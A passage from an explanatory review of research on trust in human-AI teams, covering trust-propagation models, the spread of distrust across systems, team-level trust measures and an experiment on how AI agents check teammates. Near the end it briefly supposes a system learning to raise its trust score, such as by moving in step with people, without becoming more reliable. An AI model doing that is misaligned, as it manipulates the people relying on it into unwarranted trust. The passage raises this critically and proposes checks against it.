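If Ben worked with the system instead, he tells Ana how far he trusts it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Write t(Ana, Ben) for Ana's trust in Ben, and so on, and k for the current session. The update is then:

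αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + ŝ × tₖ(Ana, Ben) × [tₖ(Ben, system) − tₖ₋₁(Ana, system)]⁺

βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + f̂ × tₖ(Ana, Ben) × [tₖ₋₁(Ana, system) − tₖ(Ben, system)]⁺

The ⁺ sets a negative number in the brackets to zero, so only one tally changes at a time. If Ben trusts the system more than Ana did, her good tally grows, and if he trusts it less, her bad tally grows. The increase depends on how far apart their trust in the system is, on her trust in Ben, and on her weights for good and bad secondhand reports, ŝ and f̂.

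Suppose Ana's good tally is 60 and her bad tally is 40, so her trust is .60, and both of her secondhand weights are 100. Ben reports that his trust is .30, and Ana's trust in Ben is .80. The model adds 100 × .80 × (.60 − .30) = 24 to her bad tally, and her trust falls to 60/124 = .48.

| Ben's reported trust in the system | Ana's trust in Ben | What changes | Ana's new trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
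| .30 | .80 | β rises by 24 | 60/124 = .48 |
| .30 | .20 | β rises by 6 | 60/106 = .57 |
| .30 | 0 | Nothing | 60/100 = .60 |
| .60 | .80 | Nothing | 60/100 = .60 |
| .90 | .80 | α rises by 24 | 84/124 = .68 |

A colleague whom Ana doesn't trust at all has no influence on her, which fits what Erengin and colleagues found. The model may also explain the finding that distrust spreads more easily than trust. Ben's bad report lowers Ana's trust by .12, while an equally strong good report raises it by only .08, although the weights and the gaps are the same. This is because her trust started above .50, so it had further to fall than to rise. Researchers comparing how easily trust and distrust spread should therefore report people's starting level of trust.

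Two features of the model seem doubtful for a ward. A report of .60, which matches Ana's own trust, changes nothing, although a second nurse independently reaching the same view should arguably make Ana surer of hers. The model also treats repeated reports as new evidence. If Ben reported .30 three times, Ana's trust would fall to .48, then .43, then .40, even if he was complaining about the same mistake each time. Repetition was not a problem in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, because each report followed a new session with the machine.

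In that experiment, 15 pairs of people searched simulated sites for threats with two drones. Drone A detected threats with 90% accuracy and drone B with 60%. In each of 15 sessions, the drones were randomly assigned within each pair. At the end of a session, participants saw how many of the ten locations they and their drone had judged correctly, rated their trust in that drone and sent the rating to their teammate. Each person then rated their trust in the teammate and in the drone the teammate had used. The model assumes that people report their trust truthfully, so bonuses depended on the pair's joint performance to encourage cooperation.

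Guo and colleagues compared the model with a version that includes only direct experience, in which ŝ and f̂ are zero. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error between predicted and reported trust on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Model | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience and teammate's reports | .057 | .082 |
| Direct experience only | .085 | .107 |

Including the reports cut the error by about a third for drone A and a quarter for drone B, and both improvements were statistically significant.

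The comparison gives the full model an advantage, though, because that model has six adjustable parameters for each person and drone, compared with four in the simpler version, and the researchers measured the error on the same 16 ratings they used to fit both models. Extra parameters nearly always reduce that kind of error. A stricter test would fit both models to the first ten sessions and see which better predicts the last five.

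The simpler version also can't change its prediction for a drone in a session when the person didn't use it, so any change in those ratings favors the full model, whatever caused it. The teammates' reports were real, so they also reflected the drone's actual performance, which the person had seen in other sessions. Researchers could test influence directly by having the computer sometimes replace the teammate's score with a random one, then measuring how far the person's next rating moves. Without that test, the ratings may have changed for another reason, such as a person watching drone B fail and changing their mind about drone A without any help from the teammate.

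### Whether one faulty system lowers trust in the others

When one of several machines fails, Ana may lose trust only in that machine, which researchers call component-specific trust. If she also loses some trust in the others, they call it system-wide trust.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments from the early 1990s in which John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, but trust in the others could change independently of it, a pattern known as component-specific trust.

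Later experiments mostly found the opposite. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), David Keller and Stephen Rice had people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight, with an automated aid for each gauge. Each aid was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and an unreliable aid reduced people's trust in the reliable one. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people monitored two gauges while tracking a moving target, and Keller and Rice again compared system-wide and component-specific trust.

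With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system, so people might reasonably have blamed the whole. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the effect persisted in two later experiments, one with four gauges and one with eight, each with a single faulty aid. With eight gauges, false alarms spread more distrust than missed problems did. If the same happened on the ward, an infection alarm that kept sounding for healthy patients might make Ana doubt the treatment system too.

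Rice and colleagues then tested the effect with written scenarios. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car, some of them with a faulty low-fuel light. Participants rated their trust in the failed device and four others, such as the autopilot or the brakes, from −3 to +3. Those who had read about a failure gave lower ratings on average, and the failure accounted for 37% of the differences between people's average ratings in the first study and 33% in the second. But those averages include the failed device, so they overstate how much distrust spread to the others.

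The researchers also looked at what kind of person generalizes most. In both studies, negative feelings about failing automation were the only one of about a dozen characteristics that predicted the loss of trust in the other devices. But the researchers asked about those feelings after the scenario, so the imagined failure could have produced some of them.

In principle, designers could limit the spread by making the parts of a system easier to tell apart, but this has had mixed results. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged four drones together even though the drones differed in color, size and wing shape. Their own study tested voices instead, with 82 students controlling the lights in four rooms of a simulated house through either one voice assistant or four with different names and voices. All the lights worked perfectly for 12 rounds. In the next 48 rounds,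 the living-room lights were only 60% reliable, while those in the other rooms still worked perfectly. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice, other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices, other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

Trust in the faulty part fell in both groups. With four voices, trust in the other rooms barely changed. With one voice, it rose by about 19 points, whereas earlier studies had found a fall. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because trust in the working parts changed when another part failed. The contrast effect that Chung and Yang found in some people is the more natural explanation.

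The students may also have been learning that the other three rooms worked. After 12 perfect rounds, their trust in those rooms was only about 46, so it had plenty of room to rise over 48 more rounds. Lopez and colleagues consider this possibility, but their design can't rule it out because no group kept four perfect rooms throughout, which would have shown how much trust rises with practice alone.

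People's use of the automation did not clearly follow their trust ratings. With one voice, use for the three working rooms rose from about 34% of rounds to 51%, while with four voices it stayed at about 35%. This resembles the trust ratings, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Rice and colleagues note that the original evidence for system-wide trust came from behavior, so it strictly concerns reliance, not trust. To compare new results with both kinds of study, a researcher should record both trust ratings and use for each part of the system separately.

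Experience may explain why the studies disagree. Lopez and colleagues point out that most participants were students who had spent less than an hour with the system, while three studies that lasted several days are among the few to find component-specific trust. In a study that Dolan reported in 2024, 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. An unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and suggested abilities made no difference either. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, warned that it was small and needed replication. Thirteen pilots could easily be too few to detect a modest spread of distrust from one drone to the others.

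Freedom to choose could also matter. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a second task. People who are too busy to judge each machine may have to treat them all alike. The students with the smart lights had no time limit and could do everything by hand.

Distrust of one AI system may spread to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. Poor performance by one made them less willing to use the others, even though these were unrelated. The experimenters attributed the effect to people's beliefs about how well humans and AI can work together, which are closer to trust in a pair or a team than to trust in one system. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports a similar effect in moral judgments. People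 who saw one AI do harm generalized to all AI systems more than people who saw a person do harm generalized to all humans.

### When spreading distrust is reasonable

Many of these researchers treat system-wide trust as an error, which it is if the machines are independent. The machines on Ana's ward are not independent, because the monitoring system passes its readings to the treatment system. If the monitoring system misreads a child's heart rate, Ana should trust the treatment system less for that child. The two systems might also come from the same company and share a weakness. Lopez and colleagues note that a designer may want operators to stop using a whole factory once one part fails, if safe operation depends on every part.

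Whether Ana has lowered her trust in the treatment system too much therefore depends on how the systems are connected. Suppose the treatment system is right for 80% of patients when the readings are correct and 50% when they are wrong. If a fault makes a tenth of the readings wrong, the treatment system's expected success rate falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. A small drop in Ana's trust would be well calibrated, but a drop from 80% to 40% would be too large.

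To measure the spread on the ward, a researcher could randomly assign nurses to a simulated shift in which the monitoring system either makes mistakes or works properly. Every nurse would rate both systems before and after. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the failure from the effect of practice, which the smart-home study couldn't do. To check whether people recognize the connection between the systems, the researcher could repeat the test with a version of the treatment system that takes its readings from another source. Trust in the treatment system should then fall less. If it falls just as far, the nurses are probably judging "the AI" as a whole.

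Both kinds of spread can happen in one conversation. Ben tells Ana that the monitoring system missed a patient's fever, and she then trusts both that system and the treatment system less, though she has seen neither fail. If researchers asked her only about the monitoring system, they would record Ben's influence on her trust in it but miss the drop in her trust in the treatment system.

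## Measuring a team's trust while it works

Suppose the treatment system recommends a drug at 2 a.m. for a patient who is allergic to it. Ana, Ben and Cy stop using the system for two hours, then see it get several patients right and start using it again. At the end of the shift, each of them rates their trust in it 5 out of 7. The ratings are identical, but they don't show that the ward worked without the system for two hours.

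### Why questionnaires suit working teams badly

Asking more often would catch the dip, but it would also interrupt the team more often. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, write that surveys interrupt work, depend on people's memory and their wish to look good, and treat trust as fixed although it changes. In a search-and-rescue mission, surveys take time away from rescuing people.

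Interruptions disrupt a team more than a person working alone. If Ana stops to answer, Ben may have to wait for her. The nurses also need to answer at the same moment. If Ana rates the system just before it makes a mistake and Ben rates it just after, they will seem to disagree only because they answered at different times.

The number of ratings grows with the team, too. In *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (Ficke, Addis and colleagues, 2023), one person searched for survivors and bombs with two pairs of robots, each made up of a drone and a ground vehicle. Every ten minutes, the person used a pop-up to rate their trust in each robot and in the whole team. That makes 30 ratings in an hour, even with only one question about each robot and the team. On the same schedule, each of the three nurses would rate two colleagues, two AI systems and the team 48 times in an eight-hour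 shift, or 240 ratings per nurse.

### The argument from interactive team cognition

Another approach is to study how team members interact instead of questioning them individually. Its main theory is interactive team cognition. In *Interactive team cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013) argue that team cognition is an activity, that it is inseparable from its context, and that researchers should measure it at the level of the team. The usual view, by contrast, is that a team thinks well when its members have similar knowledge.

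Suppose the monitoring system reports that a patient's pulse is slowing. Ana mentions that the patient started a new drug at noon, Ben remembers that this drug can slow the heart, and Cy calls the doctor. None of the three nurses had enough information to see the danger alone. Testing each nurse's knowledge the day before would not have shown whether they would combine what they knew. *Team Cognition as Interaction* likewise argues that team cognition lies in how members interact, not in what each member knows.

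This approach also suits teams with AI members, because researchers can record an AI system's messages and actions in the same way as a nurse's.

Applying the theory to trust takes an extra step, though, because a group can plausibly make a decision together, but trust is an attitude that somebody has to hold. Reliance also has causes other than trust, as Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*. If the nurses on one ward discuss every recommendation and those on another don't, the first group may trust the system less, or they may be following a hospital rule that requires two signatures.

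Researchers therefore need independent evidence that a measure of interaction reflects trust. Most compare the measure with a questionnaire. The faults of questionnaires led researchers to look for other measures, but a questionnaire can be accurate at the few moments when people have time to answer it. A measure that agrees with it at those moments could estimate trust between them. Experiments give stronger evidence. A researcher can test whether the score changes when one teammate is made less reliable but stays the same when everyone is made busier.

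### What team members say

In a paper for *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Human-AI Team Trust* (2026), a special issue of Interaction Studies, Kucukosmanoglu, Johnson and colleagues analyzed the sentiment (how positive or negative a message is) of what expert military teams said during simulated combat missions with AI support. They classified the messages with two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2. Professional teams use words differently from the text these models learn from. "Target destroyed", for example, is good news on a combat mission. The researchers therefore trained the models further for this setting, which made them more accurate.

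A simple way to turn such labels into a score is to subtract the number of negative messages from the number of positive ones and divide by the total number of messages. If the nurses exchanged 40 messages in an hour, 24 positive and 6 negative, the score would be (24 − 6)/40, or .45.

In the military study, sentiment correlated with questionnaire measures of both trust in the team and trust in the AI systems. That is encouraging, but sentiment alone can't easily separate the two kinds of trust. For example, "That alarm is useless" and "Ben never answers" are equally negative. A researcher who wants separate scores has to sort the messages by whom or what they are about. Some negative messages, such as a complaint about the staff rota, are about neither the team nor the AI systems.

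In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle Simulator*, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) used software to transcribe soldiers' speech during simulated missions and count words of different types, such as emotional words, words about companionship, and adjectives. They then compared each soldier's counts with that soldier's questionnaire answers across missions, so that a naturally talkative person would not look unusually trusting.

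How much soldiers said was related to their trust in their human teammates. Before the analysis, the researchers thought this link could be positive or negative, since people may talk more freely to someone they trust but may also give longer instructions to someone they don't. The use of adjectives was related to trust in the automation.

These results need to be confirmed because the researchers examined about 300 variables, including heart rate and brain signals. Even if none were related to trust, about 15 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance for each questionnaire. Crowell and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and plan studies in which they change the level of trust themselves.

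### Whether the machine is "he" or "it"

The words people use for a machine may also reveal what they think of it. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cohen, Demir and colleagues, 2021), 22 pairs of people operated a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. One person navigated, the other took photographs, and both exchanged text messages with a pilot they believed was a computer. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary.

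As the messages came in, two experimenters marked those that treated the pilot as a person, for example by calling it "he", asking how it felt or saying "please". They also marked those that treated it as an object, for example by calling it "it". The scores were the percentages of all messages in each category.

The experimenters agreed better about objectifying messages (a Cohen's kappa of .74) than about personifying ones (.51). Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

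κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 messages as personifying, and both mark the same 12. They agree on 84 messages, but they would agree on about 68 by chance, so kappa is (.84 − .68)/(1 − .68) = .50. They agree on only 12 of the 28 messages that at least one of them marked.

People seemed to personify the pilot less in the eighth and ninth of the ten missions than in the second, and to objectify it more over time. The photographers' trust in it also fell. But the overall tests for change across missions were not significant, and participants rated their trust only twice.

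In the special issue, Cohen, Chiou and Cooke report a fuller analysis of a study with the same design. They found that personifying language did not correlate with trust, and suggest that people personify machines to make communication easier. Objectifying language was the better indicator, because people who used it more saw the pilot as less trustworthy. Neither kind of language was related to team performance.

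If everyone on the ward had called the treatment system "it" since it arrived, a researcher could learn little from the word. A change in one nurse's language would be more informative, provided the researcher also asked that nurse about trust.

### Timing and coordination

Researchers can ignore the content of messages and record only who acts, when and in what order. In the aircraft task, the navigator sends the pilot the limits for the next target, the pilot agrees on a height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. Researchers can use a log of these messages to measure the delay at each step and how much it varies. An earlier analysis that Cohen and colleagues cite found that people trusted the pilot more when its messages were timely and predictable.

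Good timing may be a cause of trust rather than a sign of it. A teammate who answers promptly earns trust, so the log may mostly describe how well the teammate works. To measure the navigator's trust from timing, a researcher would have to look at the navigator's own behavior.

Researchers disagree about whether a quick response reflects more trust or less. Ficke and colleagues assume that people who respond quickly to a robot are on the alert for problems and so trust it less. Webb and Hunt write that quick decisions can reflect more trust in tasks where team members depend on one another. If Ana answers the monitoring system within seconds, she may think its warnings are usually real, or she may be worried about what it will do next.

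Researchers can measure how some teams move together. In an experiment by Webb and Hunt, 22 participants each searched a space of about 200 square meters with two wheeled robots, while an ultrasound system tracked the movements of the person and the robots. In one condition, the researchers cut off communication with the robots partway through. Participants filled out trust questionnaires before and after the mission, and the change in their trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. With 22 people, the experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about .57 or more. Webb and Hunt suggest that lost trust made coordination harder, but also that moving in step can build trust.

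Crowell and colleagues measured coordination between soldiers by comparing changes in their pupil size, which varies with mental effort and emotion as well as light. They smoothed each soldier's pupil data over about 85 seconds and calculated how closely each pair's data rose and fell together. The average correlation was .25 for two soldiers controlling the same vehicle and .14 for other pairs.

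Pairs with more similar pupil data also rated the team's cohesion (r = .23) and cooperation (r = .15) somewhat higher. But the same few soldiers appear in many of the 203 pairs, and neither correlation was significant when the researchers compared the 16 missions instead. Two people in charge of one vehicle also deal with the same events, so their pupils would change together even if they distrusted each other.

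### Checking a teammate's work

How often people check a system's work is easier to connect to trust than pupil measurements are, since people have less reason to check work they expect to be right. In the rescue simulation by Ficke and colleagues, participants could open a menu showing how many targets each robot had dealt with and how many mistakes it had made. The researchers planned to count how often participants opened it, assuming that less trusting people would do so more often. The log of these checks gives separate counts for each robot, each pair of robots, all drones, all ground vehicles, and the team.

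They planned to test whether the measure matched the questionnaires and whether it was unrelated to things that theory separates from trust, such as team cohesion. The second test is questionable because Crowell and colleagues treated ratings of cohesion as a sign of team trust, so a correlation with cohesion would count against a measure in one laboratory and for it in the other. Workload would be a better comparison, because a busy person checks on teammates less, whatever they think of them.

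### What AI agents pay to check one another

An AI member of a team can check its teammates too, so researchers can study members that can't meaningfully answer a questionnaire. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) built a game in which an agent has to give something up to check a teammate. Four agents each solve one simple arithmetic puzzle, and together their answers form a password. For each of the other puzzles, an agent can see which teammates have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

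In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin from its starting pool of four to look at another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer the password. If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes with its remaining coins. A wrong password eliminates the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random, so continuing to check is also risky.

Three of the agents, A, B and C, are copies of the model that Chen is testing. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines when it gives a wrong answer. The others are never told that D was wrong and have to infer it, for instance from a failed password or two competing answers to D's puzzle.

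Models differ in how cautious they are to begin with, so the raw number of checks doesn't measure trust. Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games, and measures trust as the drop in checking when the model can remember that D was reliable. The share of checks aimed at D shows how much of the model's suspicion after a mistake is directed at D.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D after it failed once |
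|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 26% | 22% |

The first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% when agent D was reliable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked. After D failed once, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their checks on D, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the whole team, including agents that had made no mistake.

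That difference depends on how D failed. After D failed twice in a row at the start, Opus and Sonnet aimed 53% and 57% of their checks at D. When the two failures came four games apart, they aimed only 37% and 24% at D, even though the second failure was more recent. Opus and Sonnet may therefore need a clearer pattern before they single anyone out. These results rest on 5 or 10 runs per condition, and Chen limits them to the six releases tested.

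The total number of checks reflects trust in the team more than trust in D. Roughly 70% of Opus's reduction was in checks on the other agents' puzzles. An Opus agent explained its restraint by citing a reliable "coordination pattern" in which everybody had escaped quickly. This is arguably an advantage for researchers studying teams, as long as they keep the scores for the team and for D separate.

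A hospital could test the treatment system in the same way before installing it. In a simulation, the treatment system could ask for a second reading of a patient's pulse, but would incur a small penalty, such as a delay. The researcher would script the monitoring system to be reliable or faulty. The result would show whether the treatment system adjusts its checking to the monitoring system's record, which asking it "How far do you trust the monitoring system?" could not establish.

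This doesn't settle whether the system trusts anything in the way Ana does, because Chen defines trust by behavior alone and makes no claim about what goes on inside the models. The comparison with a memoryless version has no exact human equivalent. A researcher could compare Ana with newly arrived nurses, but they would differ from her in more than their memory of the system.

### When checking falls because of workload

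Chen's way of ruling out a rival explanation is also useful for studying people. A model that was only saving coins would check less regardless of what D had done. Similarly, a nurse who is short of time should check everything less, while a nurse who has come to trust one system should check mainly that system less.

Suppose Ana has 100 chances to check each of three things in both January and February. In February, she checks half as many of the treatment system's recommendations as in January. The table shows the January counts and two possible sets of counts for February.

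| What Ana checks | January | February, if she is overloaded | February, if she trusts the treatment system more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment system's recommendations | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Monitoring system's readings | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben's dose calculations | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| All checks | 150 | 75 | 120 |
| Share aimed at the treatment system | 40% | 40% | 25% |

A researcher who looked only at the first row would see the same fall in both cases. The other rows help identify the cause, but they can mislead. An overloaded nurse may first drop the checks that seem least necessary, so a larger share of her remaining checks would be on teammates she already distrusted. Ana could also have come to trust everyone more, which would look like overload.

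The researcher should therefore compare equally busy hours, using the ward's records of patients per nurse and alarms per hour to define a busy hour.

| Treatment system's recommendations | January | February, if she is overloaded | February, if she trusts the system more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that arrive in busy hours | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Share she checks in quiet hours | 70% | 70% | 35% |
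| Share she checks in busy hours | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Share she checks overall | 60% | 30% | 30% |

If Ana is overloaded, she still checks as often as before in quiet hours, and her overall checking rate falls only because there are more busy hours. If her trust has grown, she checks less in quiet hours too. A short trust questionnaire at the end of a quiet hour would help test which explanation is right.

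Researchers should measure workload separately from trust. Crowell and colleagues note that changes in pupil size can reflect workload and fatigue. They also trained a model to predict soldiers' trust scores from workload scores, with an error of 28% on new data. If a researcher used the same signal to measure both, correcting for workload could remove real changes in trust or leave false ones in.

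A simulation can separate the two more clearly. The researcher would randomly assign nurses to a quiet or a busy shift, and to a system that makes few mistakes or many. Comparing nurses with the same workload would show how much their checking depends on how often the system makes mistakes.

In both Februaries, 70 of the treatment system's recommendations go unchecked, but if Ana is overloaded, she also checks fewer of the monitoring system's readings and Ben's doses, so more mistakes could reach patients. An overloaded ward needs more staff or a quicker way to check, but if the staff trust the treatment system more, the ward needs to find out whether the system deserves that trust.

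### Keeping trust sufficient

Webb and Hunt propose that teams of people and robots in dangerous places use such measures during the work itself. The aim, which they call "trust satisficing", is to keep trust good enough for the task instead of as high as possible. They would leave survey pop-ups out of real missions. Instead, each robot would keep estimates of how far it trusts each teammate and how far that teammate trusts it.

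The estimates would come from a Bayesian belief network, a model that updates the probability of something hidden, such as Ana's trust, as evidence arrives. Evidence that she trusts a robot less could include overriding it more often, watching it more closely, keeping farther away or sounding frustrated.

A team's pattern of communication could provide evidence about the team as a whole. For a team of five, Webb and Hunt suggest calling communication sparse when members are in contact with fewer than 1.5 others on average, which might indicate low cohesion. If the only contacts in an hour among the three nurses and two AI systems are between Ana and Ben, Ana and the treatment system, and the two systems, the average is 3 × 2 / 5 = 1.2. That counts as sparse, although it may only have been a quiet night.

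The robot then compares the estimated trust with what the task needs. If trust is too low, it can explain itself or apologize, or people can take more control so that the task needs less trust. If people trust it more than it deserves, it can warn them of its limits, which Webb and Hunt call trust dampening. If Ana didn't trust the monitoring system enough to let it stop a drug, the system could ask her to approve that decision instead of trying to raise her trust.

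Chen's game offers some support for aiming for enough trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, earned the fewest coins in all six conditions, and 99% of its eliminations happened because nobody volunteered. But the game penalizes delay heavily, so more checking could be better on a hospital ward where a wrong dose is worse than a late one.

The larger risk is that a system will learn to raise the score without deserving more trust. Webb and Hunt suggest that synchronized movement could help repair trust. A robot that kept in step with Ana to repair her trust would raise its movement score, and perhaps her trust, whether or not it had become more reliable. "Enough trust for the task" therefore has to include a check on how well the system performs. The hospital could also give the nurses a short private questionnaire after some shifts, and stop acting on the automatic estimates if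 they no longer matched the answers.

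## What team-level measures have found

Ana, Ben and Cy can already rate one another and each AI system separately. A question about the whole team takes more of their time, so it should add information that the separate ratings lack. It could do this in any of three ways. People who give their teammates the same ratings might still differ in how much they trust the team, which would show that the two attitudes are distinct. Team trust might change while trust in each member stays the same, for example when a new rota stops the nurses from meeting at handover. Or team trust might predict a result, such as how many of the system's mistakes the ward catches, better than the separate ratings do.

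### When people believe a teammate is an AI

The study of team trust by Georganta and Ulfert described earlier was the second of two experiments. In both, students designed a fitness app by text chat, and in about half of the teams the software developer was a person posing as an AI. Teams chose one of three options for each of six functions, such as reminders, and members had to share what they each knew to find the right one. Every developer practiced the same rules of communication, such as sticking to the facts and avoiding emotions, so the teams differed mainly in whether members believed the developer was an AI.

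The first experiment had 247 teams of two, each with a designer and a developer. The second had 106 teams of three, which also included a marketing expert. The researchers measured cognitive trust, which rests on a teammate's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on care and emotional ties. The table gives averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Whose trust in whom | Developer presented as an AI | Developer presented as a person | p |
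|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of two: designer's cognitive trust in the developer | 3.95 | 4.25 | below .005 |
| Teams of two: designer's affective trust in the developer | 3.40 | 3.51 | .378 |
| Teams of two: designer's trust in the team | 3.80 | 4.00 | .061 |
| Teams of three: colleagues' cognitive trust in the developer | 3.93 | 3.95 | .869 |
| Teams of three: colleagues' affective trust in the developer | 3.21 | 3.44 | .097 |

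In the teams of two, believing that the developer was an AI lowered the designer's trust in that teammate by about .25 points. Georganta and Ulfert attribute roughly half of this to perceived trustworthiness. Designers rated a supposed AI .19 points lower on trustworthiness, and each point of trustworthiness went with .69 points more trust, which gives .19 × .69 = .13 points, with a plausible range from almost zero to .26. The researchers had also expected designers to see an AI as less similar to themselves, but the difference was small and not significant.

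The published correlations don't fit this explanation well. The developer's label is almost unrelated to the designer's earlier rating of trustworthiness (.01), and that rating correlates only .32 with later trust. Correlations this weak could explain about 15% of the differences in trust, but the researchers' model explains 64%. The model may have used trustworthiness ratings from the same moment as the trust ratings, in which case it can't show whether trustworthiness or trust came first.

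Developers who played the AI also trusted the designer less. Their average trust was 3.57, compared with 3.85 among developers who played a person. Those playing the AI knew that the designer was a person, so a belief about machines can't explain the difference. Perhaps designers wrote less warmly to a supposed AI, or the role made the developers more distant. Either way, the label seems to have changed how the two people worked together as well as what one of them thought of the other.

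In the teams of three, Georganta and Ulfert found no significant difference in trust in the developer or in the team. They suggest that teams with at least two people may be a good place to introduce an AI teammate. But this second experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more, and the largest difference between designers in the first experiment, with teams of two, was about 0.37. The correlation between the AI label and trust in the developer was −.17 in teams of two and −.11 in teams of three (plausible range −.29 to .09). The effect may therefore have been just as large in the bigger teams.

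It is also unclear which kind of trust the label lowers. In a separate experiment, Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI!*, asked 127 people to imagine that an AI or a person was replacing the data analyst in their team. Participants reported less affective trust in the AI than in the person but about as much cognitive trust, the reverse of the result in the teams of two.

### Why .82 and .42 are not comparable

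In the teams of two, the designer's trust in the developer correlated .82 with trust in the team. Even two scales that measured the same attitude would correlate only about .88 if their reliabilities were .85 and .92, which are typical of the scales in these experiments. Trust in the team also correlated more strongly with cognitive trust in the teammate (.83) than cognitive trust did with affective trust in that teammate (.65). The team questions therefore added very little, which makes sense because a team of two contains only one other person to trust.

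In the teams of three, the equivalent correlation was .42. Besides team size, the two experiments differed in when people answered, whose answers the researchers used and how much of the team the questions covered, so comparing them can't establish that team trust becomes a separate attitude once a team has three members.

The designers in the first experiment rated their teammate and their team at the same sitting. In the second, the researchers used trust in the teammate after the first design task and trust in the team after another task of up to 20 minutes. If trust in a teammate after the first task correlates .51 with trust in that teammate after the second, and earlier trust affects team trust only through later trust, the expected correlation between earlier trust in the teammate and later trust in the team is .51 × .82 = .42. This holds even if trust in the teammate and trust in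 the team are no more distinct than they were in the teams of two. The correlation also dropped over time in the first experiment, where designers' earlier ratings of the developer's trustworthiness correlated only .31 with their later trust in the team.

The .82 correlation is between two answers from one person, so a designer's good mood or tendency to give high ratings would have raised both. The .42 correlation is between averages from two people, which weakens this effect. Those averages were also unreliable measures of the team, which lowers the correlation further.

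Finally, the second experiment's score for trust in a teammate appears to cover only the developer, since its averages match the published ratings of the developer, but the team also included another colleague. If Ana's trust in a team were the average of her trust in Ben and her trust in Cy, and those two levels of trust were unrelated and equally variable, her trust in Ben alone would correlate .71 with her trust in the team. Given both this effect and the time lag, a correlation of about .72 between earlier and later trust in a teammate would be enough to produce the .42.

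A fairer comparison would ask people in both sizes of team to rate every teammate and the team in one sitting, then repeat the questions later. If team trust is a separate attitude in larger teams, the combined ratings of teammates should predict it less well there than in smaller ones, even when people give both kinds of rating in the same sitting.

### When trust in one member falls

Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, compared trust in one member with trust in the team. Twenty-one teams of two people, a mission commander and a safety officer, searched a simulated burning building for victims. Each team worked with a human navigator in half of the trials and a virtual robot navigator in the other half. Both gave the same kinds of directions when asked. The human navigator was a researcher posing as a participant, and a researcher secretly controlled the robot.

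After each three-minute trial, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the navigator and the team. Commanders trusted the robot less than the human navigator (d = 0.69, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Safety officers dealt mostly with the commander, and their trust in the two navigators did not differ significantly. Neither role's trust in the team differed significantly between the human and the robot navigator. Commanders' ratings of the team averaged 6.15 with the human and 5.79 with the robot, and safety officers' ratings averaged 6 with both.

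Team trust may be a separate attitude, so a commander can doubt the navigator and still trust the team. Or commanders may have trusted the team less, but their ratings barely showed it. The ratings were near the top of the scale, which slightly favors the second explanation, because a commander whose trust was well above what a 7 requires could lose a lot of it before choosing a 6. But the scale had plenty of room below, so a large loss of trust should have been visible.

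The size of the study matters more, because a comparison with 21 commanders can reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more. The commanders' team ratings were about a third of a standard deviation lower with the robot, half the drop in their trust in the navigator. That is roughly what we would expect if they had averaged their trust in two teammates and only their trust in the navigator had changed. The result therefore doesn't show that team trust is separate from trust in individual teammates, or even that it stayed the same.

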